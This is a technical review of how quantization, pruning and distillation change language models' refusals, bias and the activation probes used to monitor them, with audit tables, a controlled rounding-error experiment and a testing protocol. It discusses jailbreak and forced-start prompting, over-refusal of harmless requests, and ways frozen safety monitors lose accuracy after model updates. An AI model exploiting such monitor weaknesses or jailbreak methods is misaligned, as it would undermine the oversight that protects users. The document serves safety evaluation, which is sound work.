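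Elluru and colleagues built VLMSafe-420, a safety benchmark that pairs harmful inputs with similar harmless ones. In March 2026 they reported a sharp drop in refusal after pruning. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* instead reports that pruning and quantization both weaken refusal, in different ways. At the levels tested, pruning reduced LLaVA's accuracy on three sets of ordinary questions about images by 5.9 to 7.7 points, and quantization reduced it by 2.3 to 3.4. If pruning also reduced refusal more, that may only be because it did more damage overall.

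### Bias that refusal tests miss

A model can refuse every harmful request and still give biased answers to ordinary questions. In *QuantiBias*, the low-precision versions grew more biased but still refused openly harmful requests, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed the increase in bias.

Average bias scores can also hide changes. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, some answers became biased after quantization while others stopped being biased, and the two cancelled out in the average. The answers that improve may concern a different group of people from those that get worse, so an individual user may be worse off even when the average is unchanged. Auditors can find such changes by comparing each answer with the original model's and reporting the results by group.

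Multiple-choice questions about safety are no substitute for reading a model's replies. Knowing which answer is safe and declining to give an unsafe one are separate abilities, and compression may damage either. As a control, Kharinaev and colleagues' audit included a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal direction deliberately removed. On OpenSafetyMini, 63.3% of its replies were safe, compared with 93.1% for the original. Yet both versions scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about ethics, health, crime and other subjects, and the modified version scored much higher on the questions about illegal activities (70.5% against 46.4%).

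Nearly all of these audits used English prompts, though *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) also tested safety in Korean and Arabic.

### Is the loss selective?

The audits found safety changes that differ in size and even in direction. Negative numbers in this table mean fewer refusals or fewer safe replies, except in the row for Yang and colleagues, where they mean less harmful replies.

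| Study | Compression | Bits or sparsity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | GGUF Q4_K_M | about 4.9 bits | Judged refusal within 3 points of the original |
| Kadadekar | AWQ, GPTQ | 4 bits | −12 to −68 points in the seven hidden-danger builds |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# | 4 bits | +0.2 to −8.6 points |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | AQLM, QuIP# | 2 bits | −4.0 to −14.7 points |
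| von Rad and colleagues | AWQ, GPTQ | 4 bits | +1.7 to −3.1 points (misuse requests) |
| von Rad and colleagues | Wanda, SparseGPT | 50% pruned | −5 to −27 points (misuse requests) |
| von Rad and colleagues | Distillation | 43–50% smaller | −10 to −51 points (misuse requests) |
| Li and colleagues | NF4 | 4 bits | +11 to −3 points |
| Li and colleagues | Magnitude pruning | 20% pruned | +3 to −5 points |
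| *Compressed but Compromised?* | Pruning, quantization | 10–30% pruned; down to 4 bits | More resistant to jailbreaks |
| *Compressed but Compromised?* | Pruning, quantization | Heavier than above | Less resistant to jailbreaks |
| Yang and colleagues | AWQ, GPTQ | 4 bits | −0.2 to +0.6 in harmfulness rating (H-CoT prompts) |
| Elluru and colleagues | Wanda | 50% pruned | Sharp drop in refusal |

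None of these changes shows selective loss without a comparison. Kadadekar's hidden-danger rule compares refusal with a text-quality score such as BERTScore, which is a poor match, so the rule can't show that refusal is more fragile than other decisions of the same kind.

Whether a safety loss looks selective can depend on what it is compared with. In Kharinaev and colleagues' audit, two 4-bit models lost almost the same share of safe replies, 8.6 points for Llama with QuIP# and 8.4 for Mistral with QUIK. Llama lost only 1.8 points of accuracy on HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, while Mistral lost 19.9. Compared with these accuracy losses, the safety loss looks selective for Llama and mild for Mistral.

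Among the pruned and distilled models in von Rad and colleagues' audit, whether compression seems to single out refusal also depends on which ability refusal is compared with. The Minitron models kept 41% of the original Llama's misuse refusals, more than 90% of its knowledge, and 45 to 49% of its ability to follow precise instructions. Declining a request is more like following an instruction than recalling a fact, and by that comparison refusal did only slightly worse. When Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, the model kept more of its refusals (90%) than of its knowledge (84%) or its ability to follow instructions (73%).

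The same audit allows a closer comparison for bias, between BBQ and HellaSwag, although von Rad and colleagues did not present it that way. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, and a biased model tends to pick the stereotyped answer. The original Llama scored 79.15% on BBQ and 79.12% on HellaSwag, so the two tests were about equally hard for it before compression. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 83.1% and 80.4%.

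| Change in accuracy, in points | Llama: HellaSwag | Llama: BBQ | Qwen: HellaSwag | Qwen: BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.0 | −3.0 | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.1 | −6.2 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | −3.8 | −22.3 | −0.5 | −10.6 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | −10.9 | −28.7 | −6.7 | −3.8 |

With GPTQ and SmoothQuant, both models lost much more on BBQ than on HellaSwag. Both tests have thousands of questions, so sampling error can't explain the gap. This is the closest any of the audits comes to showing selective loss. The pattern doesn't hold for compression in general, because the pruned Qwen model lost more on HellaSwag, and a distilled model lost 9.7 points on HellaSwag and almost nothing on BBQ.

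Equal accuracy also does not guarantee equal margins. The original models may have answered many BBQ questions correctly by only a narrow margin, and unbiased noise would then produce the same gap. BBQ tests reading as well as bias, since some questions include the evidence needed to answer them and others require the model to answer that there isn't enough information. Separate scores for the two kinds of question, along with the original models' margins on each, would help show whether compression made the models more biased or only worse at reading.

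The closest available control for refusal is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest. Von Rad and colleagues scored XSTest so that a higher number means less over-refusal. One of the Minitron models scored 66.5, up from Llama's 57.0, and refused far fewer misuse requests, which suggests that it refused less in general. The distilled Qwen model's score fell from 54.0 to 46.5, meaning it refused more harmless requests, but it also refused fewer misuse requests, so it had become worse at telling the two apart. Only the Qwen result looks like a lost safety distinction, and the audit did not test whether the model also lost an equally difficult distinction on a harmless subject. A suitable test would be a rule, taught at the same stage of training, to decline questions about cooking but answer questions about nutrition.

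## Controlled experiments: is the change in refusal more than noise?

The audits don't show whether refusal responds to quantization in particular or to any disturbance of the same size. In November 2026, Kaya tested this by adding artificial errors to chat models' weights, as large as the errors from 4-bit rounding, and checking whether refusal changed in the same way. The experiment covers only three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each, but it has controls that the audits lack.

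### One prompt, two builds

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, converting each 16-bit original with mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. The originals and every build received the same prompts. The main 4-bit format uses plain rounding in groups of 64 weights. The models always output the most probable next token, so rerunning the same weights produced identical text.

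Kaya tested refusal in two situations. In the forced start, which used 562 harmful requests, the experimenter supplies the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and the model continues from there. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, so any weakening should be easiest to see here. In the free start, the model receives a jailbreak prompt and writes the whole reply itself. Kaya used 200 jailbreak prompts to look for effects and kept 400 others to confirm them.

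A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, classified each reply by whether it did what the request asked, with partial compliance counted as compliance. Kaya also labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand without knowing which build had produced them. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but recorded them in a private repository, not a public registry.

### A build that should change nothing

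Kaya used 8-bit builds as the null comparison, in which no real effect is expected. To check that they were close enough to the originals, Kaya measured the probability that each build gave to the original's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. The 8-bit builds differed from the originals by at most 0.002 nats per token, so a typical token's probability changed by at most about 0.2%.

Even so, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three 8-bit builds' forced-start replies matched the original's text exactly, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The labels changed in both directions, and the share of harmful replies moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none of which was significant. According to Kaya, many of these replies are close to the line between complying and refusing, so a tiny disturbance that alters one early token can change whether the rest of the reply complies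 or refuses.

At 4 bits, churn rose to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. When Kaya sampled tokens from the 16-bit originals in proportion to their probabilities, two runs of the same weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama. A list of prompts that the original refused and a compressed build answers is therefore weak evidence of damage. In Li and colleagues' audit, 7 to 14% of decisions changed without a consistent direction, which is little more than this kind of noise.

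### Two shifts in opposite directions

Two of the 4-bit shifts were too large and too one-sided to be noise. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of replies that the judge counted as compliant.

| Change at 4 bits | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start, held-out prompts | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the figures in bold were significant. When given the start of a compliant reply to continue, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%.

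The Llama result shows how McNemar's test works, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores every prompt on which the two builds agree. On 67 of the 400 prompts only one of them complied: the original on 54 and the 4-bit build on 13. If compression had no overall direction, each of those 67 prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The difference in standard errors is

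(54 − 13) / √67 = 5.0,

and a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in two million experiments. Treating the two rates as if they came from different sets of prompts would give only 3.0 standard errors. The 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B also changed about 54 labels, but they split roughly 29 to 25.

Effects chosen because they look large tend to shrink on new prompts. In the 200 exploratory prompts, 4-bit Llama complied 14.5 points less often and 4-bit Qwen3-4B 10.0 points more often. On the held-out prompts, these differences shrank to 10.3 and 3.8 points, and the Qwen3-4B effect was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Some of the smaller losses in audits of dozens of builds would probably shrink too.

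Llama's 4-bit build refused more harmful requests than the original, but it also refused more harmless ones. On 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Both changes are consistent with a lower threshold for refusing. If refusal depends on a score that is normally distributed for each kind of request, the refusal rates imply that the average harmful and harmless scores were 1.44 standard deviations apart in the original and 1.42 in the 4-bit build. The 4-bit build therefore separated harmful from harmless jailbreak-style requests about as well as the original did. The judge used different instructions for the two sets, so the close match is partly luck. The change also seems limited to jailbreak-style requests, because the refusal rate for plainly worded harmless requests stayed at about 17%.

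Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests changed in the opposite direction, falling from 26.0% before compression to 19.6% at 4 bits, but the drop was not significant after correction. Neither model gives clear evidence that compression erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

### How much depends on the judge

The automatic judge agreed with Kaya's own labels on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for the three models. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two labellers always agree, was low at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.52. The judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reached 0.86 with a human annotator on unsafe compliance and 0.91 on refusal.

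Much of the disagreement came from replies cut off at the 128-token limit, which 85% of 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies reached. The judge tended to count a reply only if the harmful content appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. By the human labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was +19.4 points (95% interval +6.0 to +33.4) instead of +6.2.

The direction of that shift is well supported. Of the 101 pairs in which the judge labelled the two replies differently, Kaya found only the 4-bit build's reply harmful in 34 and only the original's harmful in 9. The size of the shift is much less certain. Those 101 pairs contribute 4.4 of the 19.4 points, and about 14 more come from the 393 prompts where the judge labelled neither reply harmful. Kaya labelled 25 of those 393 pairs, so each one represents about 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points.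 The 14 points therefore come from a net difference of about five pairs.

A poor judge does not necessarily create a false effect, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, show with a simple formula. If a model truly refuses a share π of requests, the judge recognises a share s of the refusals, and it correctly labels a share c of the other replies, then

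measured refusal rate = s·π + (1 − c)(1 − π).

If the judge recognises the same share s of refusals and the same share c of answers in both builds, the measured change in refusal rate is the true change multiplied by (s + c − 1). An imperfect judge that is better than chance then gets the direction right but understates the size of the change. However, s can differ between the builds if compression changes how the model phrases its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests both before and after compression, and the judge never mistakes an answer for a refusal. If the judge recognises 95% of the original model's refusals but only 85% of the compressed model's, the measured refusal rate falls from 76% to 68% although the true rate is unchanged.

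Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights and found that errors in detecting refusals were large enough to matter. Their first keyword detector missed one model family's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. After they fixed this and other faults, the detector still recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusal at 4 bits. When they calibrated the result against two people's labels, the fall shrank to 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. Other audits that match phrases, including Kadadekar's table of the worst losses, could overstate damage in the same way.

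Kaya's judge is a 4-bit build. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of the decisions of a 7-billion-weight judge from the same family, about equally often for better and for worse. Kaya labelled every build's replies with the same judge, so such errors should mostly add noise. Both shifts also appeared with a second judge, Llama Guard 3, at +11.0 and −7.2 points.

### Errors of the same size that are not rounding

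Kaya then made artificial builds to find out where the two shifts came from. Subtracting each original weight from its rounded value gives the rounding error E. Each build adds a modified version of E to the original weights W and runs at 16 bits.

- The reversed build, W − E, moves every weight by the same distance in the opposite direction.
- Shuffled builds keep the same error values in each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights.
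- Gaussian builds replace the errors with random numbers from a normal distribution, scaled so that each row of the weight matrix changes by the same overall amount.
- Scaled builds add half the error or twice the error.

Applied to the four weights from the rounding example at the start, the steps give these values.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.12 | −0.31 | 0.04 |
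| Rounding error | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| 4-bit build | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Reversed | 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.32 | 0.08 |
| One possible shuffle | 0.66 | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| One possible Gaussian draw | 0.73 | 0.11 | −0.29 | 0.01 |
| Half the error | 0.70 | 0.11 | −0.305 | 0.02 |
| Twice the error | 0.70 | 0.08 | −0.29 | −0.04 |

If any disturbance of this size makes Llama more cautious, the shuffled, Gaussian and reversed builds should all comply less often, as the 4-bit build did. If the pattern of the rounding error matters, the shuffled and Gaussian builds should show an average change in compliance of about zero, and the reversed build should comply more often. Kaya tested each model in the situation where its shift had appeared. Likelihood loss is the drop in the log-probability of the original model's harmless replies, in nats per token.

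| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Likelihood loss | Llama 3.2 3B: shift | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Half | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Full (the 4-bit build) | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Double | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | 0.155–0.180 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066–0.069 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | 0.138–0.178 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061–0.067 |

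The six random builds shifted refusal by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, neither clearly different from zero. With the real error, refusal changed almost linearly as the error increased, by +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama. The reversed builds shifted refusal in the opposite direction. Neither shift was significant by itself, but both differed clearly from the real build's.

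If g is the gradient of a decision margin with respect to the weights, adding a small error a·E should change the margin by roughly a(g·E). Halving the error then halves the change, and reversing the error reverses the change. A random error is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, so the effects of many random errors average out.

Likelihood, by contrast, fell under both the real error and its reverse, which means that the drop depends mainly on the square of the error. Halving the error should therefore shrink the drop to about a quarter, and for Llama it shrank to about an eighth. Yet the half-error build's compliance with jailbreak prompts was still 5.8 points lower (p = 0.002). A developer checking perplexity would be unlikely to notice a drop of 0.005 nats. As compression gets milder, the drop in likelihood shrinks faster than the shift in refusal, which helps explain why text-quality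 scores are poor safety checks.

### A property of the build

These controls show that the direction of each shift depends on the particular rounding error in that build. Disturbing the weights does not always make Llama 3.2 3B more cautious or Qwen2.5-3B more compliant. Audits of different builds of the same model can therefore reach different results and both be correct.

Six random draws are too few to settle whether rounding errors change refusal more than random errors of the same size. Llama's random builds ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0, so the real build's −10.3 is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap is 2.8 standard deviations. Kaya's interval for the difference between Llama's real and random builds, −12.3 to −5.9 points, looks more conclusive, but it accounts for the choice of prompts and not for the small number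 of random draws. An ordinary 4-bit build may therefore differ little from a random build that happened to lower refusal a lot.

Llama's shuffled builds all moved in the same direction as the real one, by 4.8 points on average, while its Gaussian builds moved the other way by 2.5. Shuffling preserves the total error in each group of weights and Gaussian noise does not, so part of the effect may come from those totals. With three draws of each kind, the difference between them may also be due to chance.

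The results mostly fit the close-decisions hypothesis. Random errors changed many labels without moving the average much, as unbiased noise should, but each real rounding error also pushed decisions in one direction, which differed between models. Under the late-changes hypothesis, this push should be towards compliance, because rounding would undo safety training. Qwen2.5-3B fit this prediction, and its reversed build complied less often, as it would if reversing the error strengthened the training. Llama showed the opposite pattern. Kaya did not measure whether each rounding error points against the weight changes made by safety training, which would test the hypothesis directly.

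Nothing else in the study predicts which builds will shift. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, lowered likelihood in Qwen2.5-3B more than the default format did but barely changed its forced-start behaviour (−0.7 points). In Llama, it reduced compliance by 16.0 points, even more than the default did, although its errors barely resemble the default's (median cosine similarity 0.07). Builds in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format did not shift significantly in either model. Movement along the refusal direction did not predict the shifts either, since it also occurred in builds whose behaviour stayed the same.

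Kaya tested no models above 4 billion weights, so it is also unknown whether larger models behave this way. Their refusals may have wider margins, in which case the same offset would change fewer decisions. People usually run chat models with randomly sampled replies, but Kaya did this only in the runs used to measure churn.

### The same model and method, two different results

Kadadekar and Kaya both compressed Llama 3.2 3B with AWQ. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal fell by 22.7 points. In Kaya's experiment, compliance with jailbreak prompts rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −3.0 to +4.8.

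The two tests used the same model but different implementations of AWQ, scoring methods and prompts. Kadadekar used AutoAWQ, measured this loss by phrase matching, and included plainly worded harmful requests, most of which a chat model refuses. Kaya used mlx-lm's version of AWQ, a language-model judge, and jailbreaks that already succeeded 45% of the time against the original model. Kaya tested AWQ on Llama only with those jailbreaks, so the results do not strictly contradict each other.

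The text used for calibration may also have differed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, made five AWQ builds of this same Llama model, each calibrated on a different random sample from one collection of text. MMLU accuracy varied by 2.9 points across these builds and by 6.4 points across five GPTQ builds. These figures are for accuracy rather than refusal, but they show that AWQ builds of the same model can differ. Still, a loss of 22.7 points would be surprisingly large if calibration samples were the only cause.

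Software is a more likely source of very large losses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) found that a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% on a set of benchmarks where the original scored 57.2%. The drop was much smaller when the same file ran in a different program, which pointed to a bug in the first. To guard against this when testing GGUF builds, Kaya sent identical tokens to both programs used in the study and ran each 16-bit original in both. Each original's compliance rate differed by at most 2.5 points between the programs, which was not significant. Kadadekar's audit reports no such check for AWQ and GPTQ. Q4_K_M changed refusal little in both Kaya's study and Kadadekar's.

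### Measuring the noise of the test

In a comparison between a build and its original, the weights are usually not the only difference. The build may run in a different program, on a restarted server, or with its requests grouped into different batches. Each of these can alter the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes how the sums are rounded. Kübler and colleagues found that differences like these, which in theory should not affect the output, changed whether Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on 1.3 to 2.8% of benchmark questions.

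*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured these sources separately in two models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that choose from fixed options. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed.

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Server restart, llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Server restart, vLLM | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Program, batch size or low-level code, at 16 bits | 6–10 | 13–16 |
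| Quantization to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

At 4 bits, quantization had a clearly larger effect than any other source of variation. At 8 bits, its smallest effects were about as large as the noise from restarting a 4-bit build in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. One restart is not enough to measure that noise, because three starts of the same 4-bit build, compared in pairs, differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions.

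The study also tested and rejected the prediction that FP8, an 8-bit format, would be indistinguishable from restarting the original model. An 8-bit build is a useful null for net shifts, but some of its churn is a real effect of quantization. The choice of 8-bit method also matters, because Abbas and colleagues found that answers from LLM.int8(), a common one, depend on which prompts share a batch. Rearranging the batches changed 0.57 to 1.19 times as many answers as quantizing the model did.

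### How many prompts a test needs

A small enough test will miss a real loss, so finding no loss is not evidence that there is none. To support a claim that a compressed model refuses as often as the original, a developer has to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points either way, and show that the 90% interval for the change in refusal rate lies within it. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a margin stated in advance.

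The number of prompts required depends on churn, p, and on the margin, m. To give a build with no true shift an 80% chance of passing, the test needs

n = p × ((1.645 + 1.282) / m)².

Singh's formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282. This gives an 80% chance of passing the test at each edge of the margin but only a 60% chance of passing both, so Singh's sample sizes are about 28% too small for their stated purpose.

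| Churn | Prompts for a margin of 5 points | Prompts for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, like Kaya's 8-bit builds | 343 | 2,141 |
| 18%, like two of Kaya's 4-bit builds | 617 | 3,854 |

With 18% churn, for example, the required number is 0.18 × (2.927 / 0.05)², or 617 prompts. Kaya's 562 is close to that. At the same churn, an unchanged build would pass a test with 220 prompts, the number implied by Kadadekar's refusal figures, only about 8% of the time, though that test could still easily detect a 20-point loss. The required number is higher if the true shift is not exactly zero.

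### A protocol for testing one build

1. Choose the margin, the prompts and the main comparison before testing any build. Keep one set of prompts for exploring and another for confirming what turns up.

2. Run the original and the build in the same program, with identical input tokens and the same batching. If the developer plans to use a different program for the build, run the original there as well.

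3. Add null comparisons. Restart the build at least twice, and include an 8-bit build whose answers do not depend on batching. A shift in the 4-bit build counts as damage only if it stands out from these.

4. Include many prompts on which the original is undecided, since the others rarely change and add little information. Kübler and colleagues found such items by running the original ten times with a little randomness and dropping the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of a 12,032-question test and kept 86% of the changes that 4-bit quantization later caused. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, the original's margin separated decisions that would change from those that would not with an AUC of 0.99 at 8 bits and 0.78 at 3 bits, so heavily compressed builds also need some prompts with wide margins. The selection has to include requests the original answers as well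 as ones it refuses. If the original refused every prompt in the test, any change would count as a loss.

5. Test harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to tell a moved threshold from a lost distinction. Add a harmless task in which the model also has to decline. In the noise-floor study, 4-bit builds changed 2.0 to 2.6% of decisions on requests that belonged to none of the categories they knew, compared with 0.2% on requests that did. The changes went both ways, so accuracy did not measurably fall. But decisions to decline may be easy to disturb even when harm is not involved, and a test of selective loss has to allow for that.

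6. Count the changes in each direction. Use McNemar's test to look for a loss and the 90% interval to support a claim of equivalence.

7. Check the judge by hand on replies from both builds, without showing the labeller which is which. The sample should include plenty of pairs on which the judge saw no difference, because each of those stands for many others. If Kaya had labelled 100 of the 393 pairs that the judge called harmless, and not 25, the uncertainty from that group would have been about half as large.

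## Fixed probes reading a compressed model

Some developers monitor a chat model with an activation probe in addition to relying on its refusals. They train the probe on the original model and may leave it unchanged when they compress that model. In the tests so far, quantization has rarely reduced such probes' performance much. But those tests mostly measured average performance on common kinds of request, so they provide little evidence about performance on rare hazards or at very low false-alarm rates.

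### How a fixed probe can go wrong

To train a linear probe, a developer runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt. Logistic regression then finds weights w and an offset b that make the score

score = w·x + b

high when the activations x come from a harmful prompt and low when they come from a harmless one. The developer chooses a threshold on this score and freezes all of it.

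Compression changes the activations from x to x + δ, which changes the score by w·δ. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that only movement along w matters, so a large change in the activations can leave the score almost unchanged. In 4,096 dimensions, a change in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along w.

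If w·δ is the same for every prompt, only the threshold needs resetting, but if it varies at random, it adds noise to the scores. Compression can also rotate the direction that separates the two classes. Tsatsos shows that if the classes form equally round clouds, a rotation by θ multiplies the old probe's separation between them by cos θ.

The next table gives invented examples. In the original model, harmless scores have mean 0 and harmful scores have mean 4, both with standard deviation 1. The threshold stays at the value that gave 1% false alarms in that model. The rotations do not change the harmless scores.

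| Effect of compression | AUC | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1.0% | 95% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.998 | 3.4% | 99% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 88% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.993 | 1.0% | 87% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% |

### Quantization compared with fine-tuning

The largest test of fixed probes is by Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, for four monitoring tasks:

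- detecting harmful requests
- detecting personal information, such as private data in a text
- telling the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones that resemble them
- detecting high-stakes situations, in prompts written from templates.

Duan calls the XSTest task "refusal-compliance", but its labels describe the prompts and not whether the model refused them.

Duan then applied up to twelve updates to each model. Five were kinds of quantization. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices that are added to its frozen weights. Duan trained three LoRA adapters, for general instructions, safety and privacy, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter, here for safety, on top of a model already quantized to NF4.

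A cell in this study is one combination of model, task, update, layer and probe. The full design has 2 models × 4 tasks × 12 updates × 6 layers × 5 probes per layer = 2,880 cells. Duan completed only 2,520 because there were no ready-made Gemma builds for three of the quantization methods.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or NF4 weights | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
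| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of the 840 quantization cells, 16 (1.9%) lost at least 0.05 AUC, and none fell below 0.70. Duan suggests that quantization and fine-tuning differ here because they have different goals. Quantization is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which seems to keep the activations similar too. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, so there is no reason to expect the activations to stay in place.

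All 840 quantization cells come from seven builds, five of Qwen and two of Gemma, and the five probes for each layer share most of their training data, so the evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests. Seven builds is a small sample, since Kaya found that behavioural shifts depend on the particular build, but it is enough to show a difference as large as the one between 2% and 43%.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. On a type of update not in the training data, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. On an unfamiliar model, the predictor was hardly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64), so a developer with a new model would gain little by using it instead.

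### The distinction has moved

Retraining a probe on the updated model shows whether the update erased the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts or only moved it. In 42 cells where Duan tried this, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the information was still there.

Duan found a way to repair the old probe without the labelled prompts that retraining needs. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models, then fits a map A that approximately recovers the original activation from each updated activation x. The old probe then scores A·x instead of x. For example, if an update had only swapped two directions in the activations, the map would swap them back.

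Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from fine-tuned models. In 105 the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but most repaired probes did much better. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the gains did not come simply from adding a map.

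Realignment may work less well for rare hazards. The map depends on the prompts used to fit it, and if few of them concern nerve agents, it may not restore the directions that distinguish questions about nerve agents. The sample text used by AWQ and GPTQ raises the same concern. Duan did not test whether realignment works less well for rare hazards.

### One weak layer in a smaller model

Averaging over layers can hide a failed probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained XSTest probes on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, then froze the probes and quantized the models.

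| Change in AUC, in points | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, NF4 | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 8 bits | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NF4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8 bits | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The figures for ordinary and one-layer anchored probes are averages over six layers. On the 3B model, most of the ordinary probes' loss came from a single layer. If that layer accounted for all of the loss, its probe lost about 22 points of AUC under NF4, enough to ruin a monitor that relied on that probe. The 7B results are consistent with Duan's finding that quantization barely affects XSTest probes on that model.

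Bakker and Louizos train an anchored probe on the angles between each prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of anchor prompts, rather than on the activations themselves. Their most robust version joins the activations from six layers into one vector before measuring the angles, and it lost at most 0.3 points after quantization.

Combining layers probably contributed more to robustness than the anchors did. Anchored probes that used one layer at a time degraded almost as much as ordinary ones. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers together might therefore have been just as robust, but the comparison doesn't include one.

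Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned both models on the same refusal data with LoRA and QLoRA. On the 3B model, ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.7 points under LoRA and 9.3 to 9.8 under QLoRA. On the 7B model, they lost 5.1 to 8.1 under LoRA and 4.8 to 5.8 under QLoRA. QLoRA was no worse overall, which casts doubt on Duan's conclusion that fine-tuning a quantized model is especially damaging. Duan's QLoRA group contained only a safety adapter, while the LoRA groups also included general and privacy adapters, so part of the gap between 54% and 43% may reflect what the adapters were trained to do.

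### Probes carried to distilled models

Probes can still work after distillation, even though it changes the weights much more than rounding does. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had no chat training and had 7 to 32 billion weights. He then applied the probes unchanged to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training the same base models on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model, R1.

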